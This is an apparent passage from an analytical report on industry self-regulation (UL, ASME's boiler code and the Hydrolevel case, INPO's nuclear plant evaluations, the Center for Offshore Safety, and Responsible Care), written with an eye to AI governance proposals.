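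American cities usually had volunteer fire companies before they had many insured buildings, so insurers there gave the companies money without taking control of them. Some insurers tried to save buildings by rewarding the first company at work on a fire, but a company could also win the reward by delaying the others. One Pennsylvania insurer paid $3 for fires in which the insurer had an interest, and one in Hartford apparently paid $5. Rivalry between volunteers was already fierce, and historians of the fire companies say these rewards made it worse. In Pittsburgh, some companies sent men ahead to put barrels over the hydrants and sit on them until their own engine arrived.

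The fire patrols, which protected goods from water and smoke, were a more successful joint venture. In 1958 nearly 200 insurers jointly employed 180 patrolmen in New York. Harper (1958), in *Fighting Fires Privately*, reports that they answered all of the city's roughly 20,000 alarms a year, without waiting to learn who had insured the building. He puts the water damage they prevented at $25 million a year, but his essay is written in praise of private enterprise and does not explain how this was measured. Still, the patrol survived for decades despite free-riding, perhaps because so many buildings were insured and city firemen did the most expensive part of the work.

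### Underwriters Laboratories

Electric lighting brought a hazard that insurers could not assess by walking through a building, because badly made switches and wires look much like good ones. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for electrical installations, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed them. But the rules were of limited use unless someone could tell which products were safe. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair for insurers, opened a small testing laboratory there in 1894 with insurers' money. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

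UL's tests gained influence in stages. Engineers tested a manufacturer's sample against a written standard, and from 1898 UL published a list of the devices it approved. Insurers gave better terms to buildings that used listed devices, so builders asked for them and wholesalers stocked them. In 1897 insurers, engineers and the electrical trades agreed on a National Electrical Code, which cities and states then adopted as law. The code requires approved equipment, and local inspectors, who have no laboratories, generally accept a UL listing as grounds for approval. As the code was adopted, manufacturers without a listing came to have trouble selling at all, although no law ever required every product to have one.

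Insurers paid most of UL's early costs. As the UL mark became more valuable, manufacturers submitted more products and paid for the tests, and by the early 1920s their fees supported the laboratory. Manufacturers also pay for unannounced factory visits, in which UL inspectors check that current production matches the sample UL tested. A manufacturer that fails can lose the right to use the mark. In 2024 UL's testing business, UL Solutions, went public on the New York Stock Exchange, while a nonprofit that writes standards kept control of the company.

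In 1894 insurers paid for UL's tests and lost money if a dangerous switch passed, whereas today manufacturers pay and usually want their switches to pass. This difference matters for the AI proposals that cite UL as a model. It is hard to establish whether the change made the tests more lenient, because the number of electrical fires also depends on how much wiring is in use, how old it is and who installed it, and all of these changed over the same period.

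UL may be able to stay strict because it has thousands of clients and could lose one without much harm, and because its mark would be worth little if insurers and building inspectors stopped trusting it. But manufacturers can now go elsewhere. Since 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, has run a programme that recognises competing laboratories to test equipment for American workplaces. Competition limits what UL can charge, but it also gives laboratories a reason to please their clients. The agency audits the laboratories it recognises, so it now does some of the checking that insurers once had reason to do themselves.

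### The boiler code becomes law

In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts soon wrote detailed rules for building boilers. Ohio followed, and manufacturers risked building boilers that were legal in one state and illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society, appointed a committee in 1911 to write a uniform code and published the first edition in 1915. States could adopt the code by referring to it in their laws instead of writing their own.

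By 1982, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the code, according to the US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The code had grown to about 18,000 pages, and ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about its meaning. ASME's members were individual engineers, and its income came partly from selling the code. But volunteers did much of the work, and many of them worked for the companies whose products the code covered.

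State officials could refuse to adopt a new edition, but they were much less likely to notice a letter explaining a single paragraph, such as the 1971 letter that crippled a company.

### Hydrolevel and the letter

If the water in a heating boiler falls too low, the boiler can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades with a cutoff that used a floating bulb. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold one that used a fixed probe. Boiling water surges, so the surface can drop below a probe for a moment while the boiler is still safely full. Hydrolevel added a short time delay so that these brief drops would not stop the fuel. Early in 1971, Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer of McDonnell & Miller.

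A McDonnell & Miller vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who was an executive vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin as usual. Hardin wrote in reply that with a delay there was no assurance that the water would stay above the danger point. He avoided showing this answer to the full subcommittee by treating it as an "unofficial communication," and an ASME employee signed it and sent it on the society's letterhead.

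The reasoning was wrong because the code required the fuel to stop by the time the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, and a probe mounted high enough could meet that requirement even with a delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME conceded in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit delays, but in the same letter it "confirmed the intent" of the original answer. Customers stayed wary. An internal ASME investigation in 1974 cleared everyone without discovering that James had helped write the question, which came out in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee the following year. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

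McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The US Supreme Court upheld its liability by six votes to three, holding that an organisation is liable for agents who appear to act with its authority, even if they are secretly working for someone else. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the conduct or if its agents had meant to benefit it. The Court replied that requiring approval would reward an association for not knowing what its committees were doing. The majority did not decide how it would treat a challenge to an interpretation made in good faith and on reasonable safety grounds.

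Justice Powell, dissenting, thought that the ruling put the burden on the wrong party. ASME had gained nothing from the fraud, but the trial court had entered a judgment of more than $7 million against it, partly because antitrust law triples a plaintiff's damages. An appeals court had already ordered a new calculation, and the case finally settled for $4.75 million. Powell feared that associations would protect themselves by refusing to answer questions about their codes, which would make everyone less safe. ASME had instead responded to the lawsuit by publishing its answers. It reviewed them, found a few that needed technical corrections, and published the corrections too. Publication also meant that a competitor no longer had to learn of a damaging interpretation from a lost customer.

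The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) uses the case to recommend committees with a balance of interests whose members disclose their personal stakes. Disclosure would have helped here, but balance alone would not have, since Hardin never took the question to his committee. A later internal memo at McDonnell & Miller suggests the letter was not an isolated lapse. It credited the company's market share of more than 70% partly to James's skill at getting code committees to "legislate" in its favour.

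### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code. For years the code accepted steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls, but did not permit plastic conduit for general use. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the 1981 edition permit it. An expert panel approved the proposal, and the association's members were to vote on it at their 1980 annual meeting.

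Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, organised the opposition with other steel companies. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote. Allied's recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal, reasoning that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them.

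Indian Head won $3.8 million in damages at trial, before tripling. Allied's defence relied on a doctrine that protects companies from antitrust liability when they lobby the government, even if they hope to hurt a rival. Allied argued that influencing the electrical code was a form of lobbying because so many states and cities adopted the code automatically. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because no government had given the association official authority and many of those voting had money at stake. Allied could argue to the association that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, or lobby states directly, but the doctrine did not protect it when it bought votes in a private body. The dissenters worried that fear of lawsuits would drive knowledgeable companies out of standard-setting.

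The National Fire Protection Association now requires 180 days' membership before a person can vote on standards at its annual meeting, and limits any one interest to a third of the votes on a technical committee. The waiting period makes it harder to pack a meeting at short notice, though a company that plans ahead can still enrol its staff. In 2004 Congress answered part of Powell's objection to the Hydrolevel decision by allowing standards organisations that notify the antitrust authorities of their work to limit their liability to actual damages. Companies that manipulate the process can still be liable for triple damages.

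Competitors brought both lawsuits after losing sales because of a rule or its interpretation. Antitrust law gives no comparable claim to a tenant whose building burns because a committee set its standard too low, and no rival has much reason to sue if a weak standard suits the whole industry. Governments that adopt a code can correct it by making it stricter or looser. Chicago, for example, has continued to require metal conduit in most buildings long after the national code accepted plastic, which may protect residents from fire and also benefits steel companies.

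## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Like many boiler explosions, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 was largely a failure of operation. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the flow from the emergency pumps that were replacing it. About half the reactor core melted. A valve had also stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, but the operators at Three Mile Island had received no clear warning.

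The accident released little radiation, but it affected every company with a reactor because they all depended on the same regulator, investors and public. Within weeks, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the other operating reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for modifications. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) counts 237 American reactors ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled, although the cancellations began before the accident because of rising costs and slower growth in demand.

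A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter ones from the NRC. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Ellis, who later ran it, says that the effort had one strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, and that the utilities faced an ultimatum to join. No law required them to, but every company licensed to run a commercial reactor has belonged ever since. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes how utilities that had kept to themselves before the accident began letting competitors' staff walk through their control rooms.

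INPO's members elect its board each year. In 2007 all 14 directors were chief executives or presidents of utilities, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The board approves the dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member owns, and appoints INPO's chief executive. Ellis and his successor, Robert Willard, were both retired admirals. A council made up mainly of outsiders advises but does not vote. The utilities also help write INPO's standards and lend it many of its inspectors.

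### An evaluation from start to finish

INPO traditionally evaluates each plant about every two years. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the process in detail because the commission was considering it as a model for oil companies. Each evaluation team has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers lent by other utilities for that one visit. INPO says the host utility may also contribute evaluators. In 2006, utilities lent more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind.

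The team first spends two weeks analysing data the plant has sent. It then spends two weeks on site, watching people at work in operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. Evaluators also observe operators handling simulated emergencies. The team needs another week to write its report, and sometimes one more to go through it with INPO's president.

The evaluators judge plants against "performance objectives and criteria," which INPO and the industry write together. These are broad descriptions of a well-run plant and often go beyond federal rules. One objective in the 1980s was that managers should monitor and assess station activities to improve them. In December 1985, an evaluator at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, wrote under this heading that managers and supervisors were not involved enough in the daily coaching of staff. He recommended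 that they watch operations and maintenance more often, and he noted a related finding from the year before. A government inspector would have had trouble fining anyone for this because it broke no rule.

At an exit meeting, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, along with impressions too subjective for the written report. INPO also grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The grade grew out of a set of indicators that INPO prepared for a meeting of chief executives in 1983. Managers wanted to know more precisely how they compared with the standard.

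Once a year, INPO's president also meets privately with the chief executives and tells them every site's grade. In about 2010, when there were 26 chief executives, roughly 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which a former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

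The utility then replies in writing to each problem and commits to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked. INPO visits weak plants more often and arranges help from stronger ones. It posts useful lessons on a website for members, without naming the plant. A channel like this could have carried a warning from Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island.

Peer evaluators know the work and take new ideas back to their own plants. They could be lenient, however, because the plant they are criticising may later send evaluators to theirs. This is less likely because INPO's permanent staff and president review the findings. The chief executives who hear the grades also have reason to want weak plants exposed, since another accident would hurt them all.

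The two-year visit is no longer INPO's main source of information. Willard said in NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a recorded panel discussion, that INPO now monitors plants throughout the year and talks continually with their managers. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, reports that INPO sorts plants into four levels of attention. Just under 70% are at the level that gets the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. This target gives INPO a reason to help plants improve, but also to rate them as improved when they have not.

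### What a utility can lose

INPO cannot fine anyone or close a reactor. Much of its influence comes from chief executives not wanting to be embarrassed in front of each other. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010. He said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors and knew less about its coal plants.

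If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, though it has never done so. Suspension would threaten the utility's cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities. NEIL covers plant damage, decontamination and lost power production. It reads INPO's evaluations at INPO's office and charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL at once and show how it would get equivalent oversight elsewhere. No utility has tried this, and the oil spill commission expected that if one did, NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing its cover.

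A utility therefore cannot easily escape INPO's demands by resigning. It could lose the insurance on an asset worth billions of dollars, and the NRC requires reactor owners to carry property insurance. The threat of losing insurance is credible partly because the insurer's owners would share the loss if a badly run plant had an accident. British boiler owners faced no such threat, since they could legally run their boilers uninsured.

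The NRC also inspects plants itself and can shut them down. INPO keeps its dealings with each member private, but it encourages plants to let NRC staff read its reports on site, and it makes sure the NRC learns of any defect reportable under federal rules. The oil spill commission says INPO also tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant. A utility that ignores INPO therefore risks drawing the NRC's attention.

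Supporting the accreditation of training programmes is INPO's one task with direct legal weight. The NRC requires plants to train their staff systematically, and it accepts accreditation by a board that INPO supports as evidence that they do. Every six years, a five-member panel of the board decides whether to renew each programme's accreditation. The NRC nominates some of the board's members and reviews the process annually. At least three members of each panel must come from outside the nuclear utilities, whereas no comparable group of outsiders decides the grades INPO gives plants.

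### The Price-Anderson pool

A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, also makes utilities share liability for injuries to the public, and limits what they can owe after an accident. Each reactor owner buys ordinary liability insurance, now $500 million for each site. If claims exceed that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a small surcharge. They pay into this pool only after an accident, in annual instalments. With about 95 reactors, the pool could raise roughly $15 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any claims beyond that.

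Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm to the public. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors that had nothing to do with the accident would pay $2 billion. This gives it a strong reason to care how other companies run their plants.

But the owner at fault also pays only $100 million for the reactor that failed, the same as everyone else. The pool therefore gives owners more reason to watch each other but leaves each with less reason to protect the public from its own reactors. NEIL's premiums, which depend on the INPO grade, partly offset this, as does the prospect of losing the reactor. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, far more than the public's claims, which ordinary insurance covered. No accident has yet drawn on the pool.

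Fear of what regulators, investors and voters would do after another accident must have mattered much more than the pool in the utilities' decision to found INPO. In 1979 the pool could charge them at most $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise this limit to $63 million until 1988.

### Peach Bottom

The case of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom, tested how much INPO could achieve by pressuring a company without the regulator's help. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the case in a January 1988 letter to Philadelphia Electric's directors. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

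| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and informs the top two executives |
| January 1986 | INPO presents its next evaluation, with the lowest grade, 5 |
| June 1986 | An NRC report criticises the plant's management |
| November 1986 | INPO raises the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO evaluates the plant again and returns it to 5 |
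| January 1988 | Pate writes to the directors |
| April 1989 | The NRC votes to allow a restart |

INPO did most of what its procedures allowed. It brought evaluations forward, sent a team to check progress, and wrote to the chief executive about his managers' defensiveness. Pate met the top two executives privately in April 1986, after operators mishandled control rods. Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving a grade of 5, although the oil spill commission says that grade triggers a shutdown. The insurer, NEIL, had been entitled to INPO's reports on the plant since November 1984, but its influence was not enough either.

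The information that closed the plant came from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO or the NRC's inspectors. The company had hired the engineers in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. They saw operators asleep on shift, failed to get management to act, and told the NRC. Interview notes that INPO read later included a report that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and other reports of video games and rubber-band fights.

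INPO had raised the plant's grade only a few months before the shutdown. Its evaluators had correctly criticized poor supervision of the operators, but a visit announced in advance was unlikely to catch people sleeping through the night shift. The NRC did no better, even though it had an inspector stationed at the plant.

*Changing Business as Usual* says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate, in his own letter, attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) likewise cites inattentive operators, and also managers who failed to identify and correct the problem.

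INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The company's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators. INPO told a committee of the board that the real problem was at headquarters, and the NRC's commissioners rejected the company's account at a public hearing in September 1987. The chairman gave the executives the strongest tongue-lashing a spokesman had ever heard from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Pate then complained in his letter that nobody at headquarters had been held accountable for the failure, although operators and the plant's managers had lost their jobs. He wanted every director to see the letter, and asked the company to show it to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their positions, and a new chief executive took the restart case to the NRC.

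The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including the company's share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history but well under 1% of the total. Keeping the plant closed was a much stronger sanction, and only the NRC could impose it. INPO gained a reputation at Peach Bottom for being able to end careers, but while the plant was running, it had warned the same executives for more than two years with little result.

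### The evidence on performance

American nuclear plants run much better than they did in 1980. According to INPO's 2007 report, the typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of what it would have produced at full power all year (its capacity factor) and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

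The financial gain is large compared with the dues. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, a 28-percentage-point increase in capacity factor yields about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth about $100 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. INPO's 2007 budget was about $0.8 million per American reactor, so the gain would exceed the budget even if INPO caused only a hundredth of the improvement.

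This helps explain why free-riding has not been a problem. Members benefit privately from INPO's advice, because an unplanned shutdown is both a safety concern and an expensive interruption. That private benefit also limits what other industries can learn from INPO's record. Better maintenance resembles the first precaution in the five-firm example, which was worth more to the firms than it cost. The figures show little about whether INPO would insist on a costly precaution that mostly benefited the public.

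It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare. After the accident, the NRC also imposed new requirements for control rooms, operator training and emergency planning, and it expanded its practice of stationing inspectors at plants. INPO and the NRC pressed for many of the same changes, often by working through each other.

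From the late 1990s, many states also opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that earned more when their plants ran more. Many reactors ended up in large fleets with specialist managers. Some of the worst plants closed, which raised average performance, and longer intervals between refuelling raised output at the rest. INPO may have influenced some of these changes, but measuring its effect by comparing 1980 with 2007 means attributing all of them to it.

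One can try to separate these causes with a model. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but he doesn't say how large the effect was. Most reactor sales came later, so they can't explain the 1998 result, but the NRC's reforms overlapped with INPO's work throughout the period. Without a comparison group of plants outside INPO, any such model has to assume what the NRC would have achieved alone.

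The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. American reactors have accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation since 1979. Even if each reactor had a one in 4,000 chance of a meltdown every year, which most people would consider too high, there would still be about a one in three chance of no meltdown in that period. Emergency shutdowns and equipment failures are more common, so they are better measures of whether plants have improved.

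If plants that received a poor grade from INPO then improved faster than similar plants that narrowly avoided one, this would be good evidence that the grades matter. Outside researchers can't make this comparison because INPO keeps the grades secret.

### Secret grades and the hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure water inside. The cavity had grown over several years, so INPO's evaluators had visited during that time and missed it. The NRC also missed it, and had agreed to let the plant delay an inspection by several weeks. The company later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition and earlier inspections.

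INPO's 2007 report attributes the event to shortfalls in the plant's safety culture and calls it a defining moment for the industry. INPO told all plants to study the case and investigate unexplained conditions, and it says its teams checked every plant's response. In 2003 it began special visits to look for this type of corrosion at similar reactors. It published principles of safety culture in 2004 and added them to its evaluation criteria the following year. These reforms were sensible, but INPO made them after its ordinary evaluations had missed one of the most serious problems at an American plant since Three Mile Island.

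The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can't easily answer that question because they can't read INPO's evaluations. They can't check, for example, whether INPO gave Davis-Besse a good grade for management while the lid was corroding.

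The usual argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. A shift supervisor who expects his words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit will say less about what goes wrong, and a chief executive may fight a grade if publishing it would lower the company's share price. INPO's members agree to keep its documents out of litigation where they can. The utilities also accept tougher standards from INPO than they would from a government, partly because failing to meet one does not create a public record of a violation.

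This is a good reason to protect interviews and detailed findings, but a weaker one for hiding the grades from everyone, including the people who live near a plant. At Peach Bottom, Pate had to ask Philadelphia Electric to show his letter to the plant's co-owners. If they had known about the grade of 5 in January 1986, they might have demanded changes a year before the NRC acted. But public grades could lead INPO to give fewer bad ones, and nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

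INPO has become somewhat more open. Willard said in 2026 that it had not been very transparent with the NRC thirteen years earlier but was now much more so, and that both had benefited. He did not report that plants had become less candid as a result. He has an interest in presenting the change as a success, but his account suggests that INPO can share more with a regulator without losing its members' cooperation.

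The NRC is giving more weight to the industry's own record. Camacho reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh has cited the industry's safety culture in defending plans to reduce plant inspections. Nieh also describes INPO's evaluations as far more intrusive than the NRC's. They may well be, but the Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO's findings have the most effect when utilities expect the NRC to act on them.

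### An INPO for offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The national commission that investigated it saw strong parallels with Three Mile Island. Oil companies had the money for a monitoring body, and they had just learned that one company's accident could threaten them all. The government owned the offshore oil and could require companies to join such a body before giving them access to it.

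The commission also saw differences between the two industries. INPO dealt with 66 fixed sites and a few reactor designs. Oil companies moved between locations with different geology, used technology they wanted to hide from competitors, and relied on contractors for much of the work. They also worried about antitrust law. Ellis lists similar obstacles. Utilities, by contrast, mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets from each other. But the commission noted that nuclear utilities had also been fragmented before 1979, so at least one of these obstacles could be overcome.

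The commission was most definite that the new body should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association, which already wrote technical standards but also lobbied against stricter safety rules. It wanted the new body to have its own inspectors, supported by experts on loan, and to start with the riskiest wells. Companies could be required to report their scores to their directors and insurers.

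In 2011 the oil industry created the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute. The centre collects data on incidents, shares good practice and accredits outside firms to audit companies' safety management. Federal rules came to require these audits, and the offshore regulator recognised the centre as an accrediting body. But an oil company chooses and pays the firm that audits it, whereas a utility has to accept the team that INPO sends.

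The centre also lacked most of INPO's ways to punish poor performers. It had no annual meeting at which every chief executive heard every rig's grade, and no industry insurer like NEIL made cover depend on membership. The government did not make membership a condition of drilling. A company that met the federal rules could ignore the centre's advice or decline to join with little consequence.

These omissions may have been as much a choice as an oversight. Because a trade association has to keep its members, it is hard for it to humiliate the companies that fund its lobbying. INPO avoids this conflict by leaving the promotion of nuclear power to other organisations. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, belonged to a trade association, and the commission thought it had relied more on informal peer pressure than on the threat of expulsion.

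### The reactor start-ups

INPO developed among utilities that already owned expensive plants and expected to run them for decades. New companies, many with founders from the technology industry, now want to build small reactors of unfamiliar designs. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, while Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible. The other four did not reply or would not say whether they planned to join.

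This does not mean the newcomers as a group have rejected INPO. Eleven reactor vendors had joined the supplier programme, including several that have never built a reactor, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. Many start-ups have no plant to evaluate yet. Joining as a supplier also involves much less than the full membership of a utility, whose plants INPO evaluates and grades. The objection from Aalo's adviser was also reasonable, because INPO developed its methods at large plants with hundreds of staff, and some of the new reactors would be a small fraction of that size.

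The newcomers also have less reason to join than the utilities had in 1979. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that the newcomers are trying to make money and tend to see INPO as another layer of bureaucracy because they have not experienced its benefits. Like the oil companies, they have designs to protect from rivals. If one of them had an accident, its investors could lose their money, but the owners of existing reactors would stand to lose far more.

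The other pressures that keep utilities in INPO are weaker here too. Reactors below 100 megawatts generally don't have to contribute to the Price-Anderson pool, so the owner of a single very small reactor would pay nothing towards another company's accident. Reactors in the pilot programme operate under the Department of Energy's authority, not the NRC's. Jeff Place, who leads INPO's work with the industry, told Gallier that INPO had not yet decided its role at these sites.

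More of the usual incentives will apply if the companies sell power commercially. Many will then need an NRC licence that requires accredited training or something equivalent, and Place says INPO already often discusses accreditation with them. Insurers deciding whether to cover a new reactor may also ask about INPO's standards. But the target date for starting the first pilot reactors was 4 July 2026, before most of these requirements would apply to them.

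## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is a code of conduct that chemical trade associations adopted after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. It was much weaker than INPO, because for about fifteen years its American members assessed themselves and none was expelled for doing badly. But researchers know more about its effects, because many chemical companies never joined, and American factories above a certain size must report their toxic releases whether or not their owners are members.

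Soon after Bhopal, another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, had a leak. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry. The large companies concluded that they could do little on their own to improve public opinion.

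Canada's chemical industry introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 those of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted it in October 1989. Makers of sulphuric acid had founded the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. By the late 1990s it had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

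### A code without an inspector

Every member of the American association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals, and emergency planning with neighbours. They required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

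Each year a member assessed its own progress and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but in the programme's first decade it never did. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The main pressure on companies that had fallen behind came from the heads of leading companies at regional meetings.

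The association had reasons to avoid stronger penalties. Its board consisted of chemical executives, and antitrust law made it risky for them to punish a competitor. The Supreme Court had upheld ASME's antitrust liability in the Hydrolevel case only seven years earlier. Expulsion would also have been a mild penalty because, as Nash notes, companies get many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without joining.

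Outsiders soon found that some members were not following the code, which required companies to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, called 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about these policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

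### King and Lenox's comparison

King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' own reports. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

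King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some do far more harm per pound than others. They based the weights on the smallest accidental spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year and each narrow line of business, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. A plant's score was how far its releases were above or below that estimate, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

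In 1990, members of Responsible Care polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same lines of business. Members also tended to be larger and better known, to specialise in chemicals and to operate in dirtier lines of business. From 1990 to 1996, members' pollution scores improved about 0.045 a year more slowly than non-members', on a scale where 1 is roughly the standard deviation among similar plants.

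This gap is small and may reflect lasting, unmeasured differences between the companies. When King and Lenox adjusted for such differences, members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the result was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

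They also compared the years before and after the code, and found that after 1990 non-members' annual reduction in toxic releases accelerated by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. Data on individual plants show a smaller gap, with accelerations of about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by almost half over the decade. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

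The measurements have some weaknesses. Members may have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox had employee numbers only for 1996, so they estimated earlier years from each plant's reported change in production from the previous year. Later researchers found those reports unreliable, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

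### Did the code attract the worst polluters?

King and Lenox explain their results partly by adverse selection, in which the firms that most need a good reputation are the most eager to join a programme that offers one. Outsiders who cannot see inside a plant may treat all members as equally responsible. A heavy polluter therefore gains more from joining than a clean company does, because it shares the cleaner members' reputation and can argue in court after an accident that it followed accepted practice. If nobody checks what members do, there is also moral hazard, because a company that joins to escape public pressure can then reduce its efforts.

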